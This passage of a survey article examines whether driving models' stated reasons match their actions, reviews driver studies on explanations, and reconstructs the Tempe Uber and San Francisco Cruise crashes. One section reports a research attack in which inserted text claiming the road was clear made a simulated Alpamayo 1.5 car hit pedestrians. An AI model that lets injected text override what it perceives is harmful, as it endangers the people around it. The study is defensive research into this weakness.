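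The researchers also edited the images. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason to move right. After they erased the truck, the model gave a vehicle entering from the right as a reason to move left, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Across the edited scenes, the new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, so the text responded to what was visible, but the trajectory didn't always follow the new text.

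### When a faithful reason is dangerous

If a sentence influences the trajectory, a false sentence can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted text into Alpamayo 1.5 to the effect that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. The text led to collisions when the obstacle was hard to see, which is also when perception is most likely to need help.

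This is strong evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's text can affect its driving, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nvidia trained the model on real roads, and the simulator's artificial images probably weakened its vision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings and found that the text had less influence relative to the images, though they measured it differently.

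Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful explanations and protection from errors in the text. When a planner follows its stated reason closely, the explanation is more faithful, but an invented obstacle or a missed pedestrian in the text can affect the driving. Ignoring the text prevents this but leaves the planner without a real explanation. CW-Net is at the faithful end of this trade-off. In the cone test, the false concept both explained the stop and helped cause it.

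### Checking the reason before the car moves

A reason may be useful as a check even if it doesn't fully determine the trajectory. If the reason calls for a stop and the trajectory continues through the junction, at least one is probably wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5.

They first judged the reasons without looking at the trajectories. They counted a reason as reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason made sense as a justification. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there or wasn't clearly visible. Reasons for routine driving were reliable most often. Of 75 reasons that involved keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes.

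Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the trajectory. So only about half of the 150 pairs had a reliable reason and a trajectory that matched it. The researchers chose scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

Among the pairs with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones, so a mismatch was a useful warning of an unsafe trajectory. To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues had language models compare each reason with its trajectory. The models did better when they also received the trajectory's position relative to the lanes, because a car following a bend can otherwise look as if it is changing lane. This information raised their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the model.

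False alarms were still common, and some unsafe trajectories matched their stated reasons. The check also can't establish faithfulness. AutoVLA would usually pass the check for direction, even though changing its stated decision has little effect on its trajectory.

### Training for better reasons

Reasons may not become more faithful as planners improve. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

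They then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to check whether a reason fits the scene, whether its steps follow from one another and whether the trajectory matches it. Rewarding a planner for passing these checks raised its faithfulness score by 4% over a leading training method. It also made the planner 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in edited scenes. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still calculate its trajectory without using the reason.

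*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the ego vehicle and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not reliably produce better trajectories for the changed scenes, although with so few models the comparison could easily miss a modest relationship.

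*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training reasons from a rule-based planner. The planner drives, and software turns the planner's own record of active constraints, safety checks and scores into text. A language model then learns to generate both the text and the trajectory. These training reasons are better than an observer's guess because they come from the process that chose the manoeuvre. They are faithful to the rule-based planner, but the language model could learn to imitate the planner's reasons and trajectories separately, so it would need the same tests as Alpamayo.

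A stricter solution is to make the trajectory follow the text. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each reason and used a simple model of the car's motion to turn them into a trajectory. This improved planning for eight of the ten models, which suggests that their reasons often contained better plans than their original trajectories did. Alpamayo 2's score, however, fell from 5.06 to 4.69. Some of that loss may come from the crude conversion, since even a human expert's actions scored only 5.93 with the same motion model.

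With this arrangement, when the language model writes "slow down because of the cyclist", the car slows down because of that text, but the cyclist may not be why the model wrote "slow down". The motion model uses only those two words, so the rest of the sentence has no effect on the trajectory. To test whether the cyclist mattered, an engineer would have to remove the cyclist from the images and check whether the language model still writes "slow down".

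## Experiments with drivers who share control

At Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation, a driver who isn't steering has to judge whether the car has interpreted the scene correctly, and may have to act if it hasn't. Unlike engineers running a counterfactual test, the driver has only a few seconds to judge the car's stated reason for a manoeuvre, using a display, a voice and a view of the road.

Experimenters usually give drivers 5 to 8 seconds to resume driving after a takeover request. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) allowed 5 seconds before the car reached the critical spot, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) allowed 7. Drivers in *Highly automated driving* (2025) had 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. At 100 km/h, a car covers 139 m in 5 seconds, 194 m in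 7 and 222 m in 8. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after the handover, when the driver's state of mind changes rapidly and the risk is higher, even if the driver responded promptly.

### Trust, understanding and safe takeover

Studies of whether explanations help drivers often fail to separate trust, understanding and safe takeovers. Trust is an attitude in which the driver expects the car to serve her goals even though it could harm her. Understanding means knowing what the car has detected, why it is acting and what it will do next. A safe takeover is an action in which the driver resumes control in time and then steers and brakes well.

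In a simulator experiment that Körber and colleagues published in 2018, 40 people went through three takeover requests, and half of the participants received an explanation afterwards. According to *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), the explanations made people feel that they understood the system better but did not significantly raise their trust. After a takeover for roadworks, trust fell in the group that received explanations.

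People can also feel informed without understanding the situation better. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a baseline in an online study of 225 people. The information improved people's ratings but not their objective situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is on the road and what will happen next.

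More trust is not always better. The safety driver who tested CW-Net, for example, was right to become more cautious after seeing its concepts.

### Wrong reasons for sound driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but gives a wrong explanation. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated videos of 10 to 30 seconds, in which a car dealt with situations such as a jaywalker, a flat tyre or a vehicle cutting in. A voice and a dashboard display stated what the car was doing and why. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving:

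- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers removed three situations in which the car's driving turned out to be imperfect. In the remaining 24, every rating fell as the errors increased:

| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
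|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row is surprising because people lost confidence in driving that hadn't changed. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) had similarly found that people who disliked a display also judged the car's abilities to be worse. The content of the error also mattered, as confidence was another 0.45 points lower when acting on the wrong message would have caused a crash than when it would have been harmless.

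Whether people should lose confidence depends on where the false reason came from. If the display takes its message from the planner's record, "cyclist" means perception has misclassified a pedestrian. The car braked correctly this time, but the same mistake could matter another time. If a separate program wrote the sentence, the error may have nothing to do with the driving. The participants couldn't tell which applied, because the researchers had written the messages. Passengers in a real car often can't tell either.

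Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the stated action right before the reason, mainly because of participants' comments and the danger of acting on a wrongly stated action. The confidence ratings don't clearly support this advice. A wrong reason alone reduced confidence by 1.48 points, and adding a wrong action reduced it by a further 0.84. This doesn't prove that reasons matter more, because the second error had less room to lower the ratings and the study didn't test a wrong action with a correct reason.

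The study also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong message is worse than no message. Participants saw the same drive three times with different messages, which probably made them concentrate on the messages. They were 23.6 years old on average, and nobody drove. Their general trust in automated vehicles hardly changed over the experiment, although they felt afterwards that they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

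If real drivers acted on these ratings, some would take over from a car that was driving properly. Kaufman and colleagues raise this possibility for Level 3, where a sudden, needless takeover could cause an accident.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

A decade earlier, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, measured how people drive after hearing an accurate message. Sixty-four students steered a simulated car that braked by itself for sudden obstacles, such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another heard the "why" message "Obstacle ahead". A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard no message.

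Students who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", went over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times during the 12 km course, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the "why" message. Among students who did not hear the "how" message, hearing the "why" message made no difference to how often they went over the edge. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave the driving to the car, although the car controlled only the brakes.

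This was the only significant result among six driving measures, with about 16 students in each group. The printed statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, but a standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083. The finding is often cited, but it is weaker evidence than those citations suggest.

The students accepted the car more when the message included the reason, with a score of 24.32 compared with 21.35. But the paper reports that the combined message, which went with the safest driving, produced the worst feelings. The paper defines higher scores as more positive, yet it gives the least positive group the higher score, 15.57 compared with 11.75. The printed scores probably measure negative feelings. If so, a manufacturer that chose its messages by customer ratings would prefer "Obstacle ahead", even though the students kept to their lane better with the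 combined message.

"Obstacle ahead" is a very small part of a derivation, because it gives one fact from perception and omits the rule that led from that fact to the braking. Later evidence from real roads also supports showing such facts. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) drove passengers on real roads and used mixed reality to overlay graphics on their view. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental load, even when the display didn't explain the causes of the car's behaviour. However, passengers have more attention to spare than someone who is steering.

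### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du and colleagues compared messages given at different times. Thirty-two people each took four rides in a simulated Level 4 car. On one ride, the car explained nothing. On another, it explained its action 7 seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained within 1 second after acting. On the fourth, it asked for permission to act.

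Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came before the action. Averaged across the two timings, however, trust ratings were not significantly higher with an explanation than without one. Asking permission didn't raise trust ratings either, and people judged the car that asked to be less intelligent than the one that announced its plan. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the rides.

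Du and colleagues attribute the differences between earlier results to timing. In several studies, including Koo's, messages given before the action raised trust or acceptance, whereas Körber's explanations, which came after the takeover request, raised neither. Timing may well be the reason, but the studies also differed in other ways. For example, Körber's participants, unlike Du's, had to take over driving.

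The rides in Du's study also contained different events. With early explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, took another route to avoid heavy traffic and stopped for an approaching police vehicle. With late explanations, it had to change lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly. Such a scare might lower people's trust no matter when the car explains itself, so the events could account for part of the difference in trust.

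The car can give a message 7 seconds ahead only if it foresees the manoeuvre, and the same limit applies to the charts that Grundt and colleagues display in advance. It would not have that much warning of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Logical methods might allow earlier notice in more predictable cases. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021) proposes combining formal logic with automated planning so that the car can predict earlier when a handover will be necessary and explain it in ordinary language.

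### When the car gives no warning

A takeover request depends on the car noticing that it has a problem. In a silent failure, it doesn't notice and keeps driving. *From Awareness to Intent* tested whether a display can help in this situation, using 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. The drivers saw one of four displays on the windscreen:

- nothing
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
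- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as roadworks or a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The only sign of a failure was a missing box around the hazard or a planned path that ran through it. A driver who saw a pedestrian without a box could infer that the car had not detected the person.

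The boxes improved situation awareness most, and the planned path increased trust most. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. This fits the idea that a driver needs to check the car's information against the road. But only 12 drivers used each display, half of them at night, and they rated their own situation awareness. Colley's online study shows that such ratings can rise without any objective improvement.

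The result for trust conflicts with Koo's, where the message about the obstacle raised acceptance and the message about the car's action did not. Koo's study used brief voice alerts and this one used a continuous picture, so the two may not be comparable. It is also doubtful that more trust was a benefit here, because the car failed six times with every driver.

### Which studies measured driving

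In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), 45 people responded to takeover cues while watching videos of a road. They responded faster when the cue identified the task they had to perform than when it was generic. An interrupting task, meant to resemble an incoming phone call, reduced this advantage but did not remove it. A cue that identifies the task can therefore speed up a response without giving a reason for the request.

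*Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* (2023) found that drivers generally took over best when explanations were spoken, and next best when they appeared on the instrument cluster. Coloured ambient light had little or no effect.

| Study | What participants did | Evidence on their driving |
|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Steered a simulated car that could brake by itself | Road-edge crossings and five other measures |
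| Du and colleagues | Rode in a simulated Level 4 car | None |
| Kim, Yeo and colleagues | Rode in real vehicles | None |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Watched videos | None |
| *From Awareness to Intent* | Supervised a simulated Level 2 car and took over | Takeover performance |
| *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* | Watched videos and responded to cues | Response times |

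None of these studies measured takeovers on a real road. Response times to a video also measure only the start of a takeover, since a driver can respond quickly and then steer badly.

### How much of a derivation a driver can use

A complete proof is far too long to read aloud during a takeover. The plain-English version of AUTO-DISCERN's merge proof covers only a fragment of it, yet has about 100 words and would take about 40 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute. Koo's combined message takes about 3 seconds, and "Obstacle ahead" takes less than 1. When a driver has 5 seconds to take over, even the difference between these two messages matters.

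In commentary driving, a method driving instructors use, the driver says aloud what he notices and plans to do. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded an instructor in London and analysed three hours of video with 87 stops and 60 lane changes. He usually announced an observation first, then his plan, and left general remarks until the manoeuvre was over. In an observation, he said which road user he had seen, what it was doing and where it was. When there was a lot to see, he picked out the most relevant observations. He also used counterfactuals, such as saying that if he had tried to go round a bus, he would have ended up behind another vehicle.

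The researchers then wrote software to produce commentary in this style. They trained a decision tree, a model that checks a series of conditions in the scene, to predict the vehicle's action. The conditions that led to each prediction became possible causes, each with a score for its importance. The software includes the most important cause and any others that score more than half as much. For example, if a red light scores 0.40, a pedestrian 0.25 and a parked bus 0.15, the message includes the red light and the pedestrian but leaves out the bus, because its score is below 0.20.

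This makes the commentary short, but it may not give the real reasons for a manoeuvre, because the tree only imitates the driver or planner. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), such a model predicted the correct action in 75% of tests. If it predicts "move" when the car stops, its chain of answers can't explain the stop. Even when the model predicts correctly, it may rely on conditions that the planner didn't use.

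The software also estimates its own uncertainty from the training examples that ended at the same point in the tree. If the proportion with each action is p, the uncertainty is:

S = −Σ p log₂ p

If 80% of those examples were stops and 20% were moves, S is 0.72. S is 1 for an even split and 0 for a group containing only stops. A car could use S to withhold doubtful explanations, though a low value means only that the tree's prediction has little uncertainty.

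The most useful line of a derivation for a driver is usually a fact she can check at a glance. In the AUTO-DISCERN merge, that would be "No vehicle detected on the left". It is more precise than "Left lane clear", which the reasoning engine had only inferred. She doesn't need to see the rule until after the drive.

How much workload such messages add for someone who has to act is still unclear. Koo and colleagues say their combined message was unpopular because of information overload, but they measured feelings, not workload. In Du's experiment, workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20 because people had nothing to do but ride, so the lack of a difference there is weak evidence about people who have to act. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, found that workload was higher when explanations not only named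 objects but also described what they meant for the car.

### When a fluent reason hides a fault

A language model can phrase a reason well whether or not it is true. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car slows down near a traffic light although the passenger has asked it to drive fast. The message gives the traffic light as the reason, promises a smooth stop and ends, "Your safety is my top priority!" It is 28 words long, or about 11 seconds of speech, and the first 12 words contain the action and the reason. The closing reassurance would sound just as good if the car had misread the scene. The researchers assessed these messages only qualitatively and found they added little for minor speed changes.

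There is good reason to worry about such reassurance. *PaperTrail* (2026), which concerns AI systems that answer questions about research papers, cites a study in which explanations tended to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on the incorrect ones. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator who trusted automation more paid less attention to monitoring. If a fluent but false explanation raises trust, it may therefore make a driver watch the road less just when she needs to notice the fault.

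Kaufman's results seem to suggest the opposite, since wrong explanations made people less willing to rely on the car. But viewers could easily detect those errors, because they could see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian. Someone who hears "Slowing for traffic ahead" at night may be unable to check it. None of the driving experiments described here combined faulty driving with a plausible false reason and then measured whether people took over.

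Vague messages can also hide faults. If the perception system misclassifies a mailbox as a person, anyone looking at the pavement can tell that "Stopping for a pedestrian" is wrong, but "Stopping for an obstacle" sounds right. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) varied how specific the explanations were in a simulator study with 39 passengers and found that anxiety increased when specific explanations revealed perception errors.

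That anxiety may serve little purpose for a passenger who can't intervene, but it could give a supervising driver a timely reason to take over. It could also lead her to take over when the car is driving well. To find out whether explanations with specific reasons make shared driving safer, researchers would need to count needless takeovers as well as missed ones.

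## The Tempe and San Francisco crashes: tracing the trigger afterwards

After a real crash, investigators have to work out why the car acted as it did from logs, video, design documents and interviews, whereas researchers in a driving experiment know what is wrong with a car's explanation because they wrote it. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators had to explain why its software had not braked for her. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. It stopped, and investigators had to explain why it then drove on with her underneath when it should have stayed still.

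### Tempe: one woman, three labels

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a Volvo SUV at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The safety driver was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software recorded. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

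| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
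| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software first detected the woman from about 107 m away but wrongly predicted where she would go. It predicted an object's path by combining its tracking history (its earlier positions) with a likely goal based on its classification. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

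Whenever the software changed the woman's classification, it discarded her tracking history, which would have shown her moving across the road towards the SUV's lane. Without that history, it first predicted that she would stay where she was. If the next reading had the same label, "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, which also kept her out of the SUV's path.

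The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a single correct classification might not have helped. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could use a person's movement to predict such a crossing, but only if it kept detecting that person and classifying them as a pedestrian.

### Which conditions for braking failed

The NTSB describes how the software responded to hazards. In simplified form, its rules were:

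- path_conflict ∧ not emergency → adjust speed or steering
- path_conflict ∧ emergency → suppress braking for 1 second
- after that second, path_conflict ∧ avoidable → brake as hard as the limits allow
- after that second, path_conflict ∧ not avoidable → sound an alert and slow down gradually

An emergency was a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. A collision was "avoidable" if the SUV could still prevent it within those two limits.

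Until 1.5 seconds before impact, path_conflict was false, so no rule called for braking. At 1.5 seconds, the woman was partly in the SUV's path, but the planner found a way to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in its path and the planner could no longer steer around her. This counted as an emergency, so the software suppressed braking. At 0.2 seconds, "avoidable" was false, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

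The one-second suppression looks like the obvious cause, but the numbers point to an earlier failure. At 2.6 seconds, the SUV was a little under 50 m from the point of impact. Braking within both limits would have stopped it in about 42 m. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 m away, and building up to the maximum permitted deceleration would have taken longer than the time left:

7 / 5 = 1.4 s

If Uber had removed the suppression but kept the limits, the SUV would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph, though the lower speed could have improved her chance of surviving. To stop in time, the SUV would have had to exceed the limits. Police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that road. If it had reached that deceleration immediately, it would have stopped in about 21 m, with almost no margin.

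The SUV slowed from 44.8 mph to 40.5 mph before the alert because, 3.6 seconds before impact, the planner had prepared for a right turn at the next intersection. An investigator reading the speed record could also mistake this slowing for the start of braking for the woman.

### Explaining a manoeuvre that did not happen

When a rule-based planner carries out a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre follows from specific rules and the conditions that triggered them. To explain why the planner did not carry out a manoeuvre, investigators have to find out why each rule that could have led to it did not produce it. They also have to consider rules that the planner lacked and safeguards outside it.

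There were several of these in Tempe. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not given its software a corresponding goal for pedestrians. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system active. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

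The safety driver looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked back at the road only about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. It said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its drivers.

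The safety driver's inattention, the missing emergency braking and the loss of tracking history could all be causes of the death under the but-for test. Choosing between them requires a judgement about who or what should have prevented the crash. The NTSB's choice of the driver's inattention is understandable, because Uber relied on her in emergencies. But the software did not check whether she was paying attention, and it did not alert her when it began to suppress braking.

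Uber also simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber's changes after the crash included keeping the tracking history, allowing for jaywalking and removing the suppression. The simulation therefore supports the changes as a group but does not show which would have been enough.

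### San Francisco: a frontal impact recorded as a side collision

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports in one regulatory filing. Neither firm was a public investigator like the NTSB. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

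Exponent measured time from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right because it detects that the space ahead is occupied. |
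| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her, which activates the anti-lock brakes. |
| +1.78 s | It stops for less than 0.1 seconds. |
| +1.83 s | It starts moving again. |
| +5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m. |

The public version of Exponent's report omits the tables of Cruise's collision rules, but the remaining text is enough to reconstruct the decision in outline:

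| Step | Statement | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | collision | Yes |
| Fact 2 | impact_at(side) | **No. The pedestrian was in front of the car.** |
| Rule 1 | collision ∧ impact_at(side) → outermost_lane_stop | |
| Conclusion 1 | outermost_lane_stop | Follows from facts 1 and 2 |
| Fact 3 | not acceptable_stopping_place | **No. The car was already in the outermost lane.** |
| Rule 2 | outermost_lane_stop ∧ not acceptable_stopping_place → pull_over | |
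| Conclusion 2 | pull_over | Follows from conclusion 1 and fact 3 |

The software located the impact from its tracking of objects just before contact. At that moment, the laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the resulting track placed her at the side of the car. If the software had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop under its rules and stayed where it was.

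The other false fact came from the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. Exponent calls the false side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. In the derivation, however, the pull-over depends equally on both. Correcting either would probably have prevented it, assuming that Cruise had no further requirements for a stopping place. It is still practical to rank the collision error first, because a wrong lane edge affects one stretch of road, while software that confuses front and side impacts could do so anywhere.

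Misclassification mattered less in the San Francisco crash than in Tempe. The software needed the woman's location, but a steady "pedestrian" label would not have changed its response because Cruise's collision rules treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user.

The car made its final stop because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Like the slowdown in Tempe, this stop is easy to misread, since it might look as if the car had noticed the woman. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them.

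In the San Francisco crash, too, the robotaxi omitted a manoeuvre. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths the robotaxi predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision.

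This conclusion fits poorly with Exponent's calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline, so a prompt reaction to the collision should have been enough. The conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, because Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than 1 second of braking.

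### What a runtime derivation would have added

The morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams met twice to analyse what the car had done after its first stop. A derivation stored with the manoeuvre would have directed them to the side collision and the stopping place, but it would not have marked either premise as false. From the derivation alone, the manoeuvre would have looked like a routine response to a minor collision.

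The car's sensors had recorded evidence against a side impact. According to Cruise's filing, a left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the first contact until the final stop. The anti-lock brakes had also activated 1.6 seconds before the car moved off. A program that checked the apparent side impact against the wheel data might have kept the car still. Such a check could also leave cars stopped in traffic after harmless bumps, so engineers would have to test how often it gave false alarms.

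In Tempe, a planner that recorded reasons only for its manoeuvres would have logged the slowdown for the turn, the plan to steer around an object and the final alert. It would have had no entry for the decision not to brake 2.5 seconds before impact, just as Autoware's crosswalk module publishes nothing when it decides against stopping.

A logic engine like the one behind AUTO-DISCERN could supply the missing entry as a proof. Applied to Uber's rules at that moment, the proof might read:

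- There is no reason to brake, because no object's predicted path crosses the SUV's.
- The object on the left will follow its lane, because it is a bicycle in a traffic lane.
- Its tracking history covers only 0.1 seconds, because its classification has just changed.

The last line would point an engineer to the design fault. But storing such a proof for every object in every planning cycle would produce a huge log, almost all of it about manoeuvres nobody expected. Saving the planner's inputs and state, then generating the proof once investigators know which object and moment matter, would be more practical. NTSB investigators built their timeline in much the same way, from recorded data and a playback that Uber gave them.

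Investigators would also need to link the software's records to one person. Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the woman, it treated her as a new object. A derivation could refer to a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle without indicating that all three were the same woman.

### Why the rule existed

A log can record that the software suppressed braking for a second without recording why the software had that rule. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that the SUV could brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over.

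Uber and Volvo also had to explain why the factory emergency braking was off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Even a perfect derivation from Uber's planner would not have included these reasons.

Exponent consulted design documents and interviewed engineers about Cruise's pull-over rule. The rule's purpose was to move the car out of active traffic after an incident. Cruise cited this purpose in a blog post about the crash, writing that the car "attempted to pull over to avoid causing further road safety issues". This reasonably justifies having the rule, but it does not fully explain the manoeuvre, because it omits the car's mistaken detection of a side collision, which triggered the rule.

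Knowing a rule's purpose helps engineers judge a repair. Engineers who didn't know why Uber's software had the suppression could see deleting it as an obvious improvement and fail to ask whether false alarms would now cause dangerous braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Its result does not show that the change would be safe at higher speeds.

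Cruise's rule of moving the car out of traffic is meant to protect people, which suggests an exception when someone may be underneath. In a recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Correcting the facts might not be enough, either. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. A driver would also stop and investigate after hitting someone with the side of the car, but Cruise's rule allowed the car to move again without confirming where the person was. The rule was therefore questionable, even though the car followed it correctly from a false fact when it pulled over.

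Testimony can be wrong or incomplete as well. In notes for a meeting with regulators the day after the crash, Cruise attributed the pull-over to remote assistance staff, who had supposedly described the collision as minor. Exponent instead traced it to the car's software. Fortune (2024) reports that even an exhaustive investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw that evening.

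### Automated analysis of crash recordings

The Tempe investigation took about 20 months, and developers produce too many crashes in simulation to spend that long on each. In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) automated part of the work for Baidu's Apollo software with a program that analyses a recording in two stages.

It first removes the parts of the recording that seem irrelevant. It divides the recording into 0.08-second frames, looks for changes in the road layout, nearby traffic and the planner's decisions, and discards segments in which the car is mostly away from junctions, crosswalks, stop signs and other road users. In tests, this removed 62% of the frames before the crash while keeping 94% of those that mattered for the analysis.

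The program then checks the remaining frames against rules based on California's traffic laws and driver handbook. One rule marks any decision to overtake at a junction or crosswalk as improper:

(on_junction ∨ on_crosswalk) ∧ overtake → improper_decision

For each suspicious frame, the program compares the paths that Apollo predicted for other road users with how they moved later in the recording. It goes through possible causes in a fixed order:

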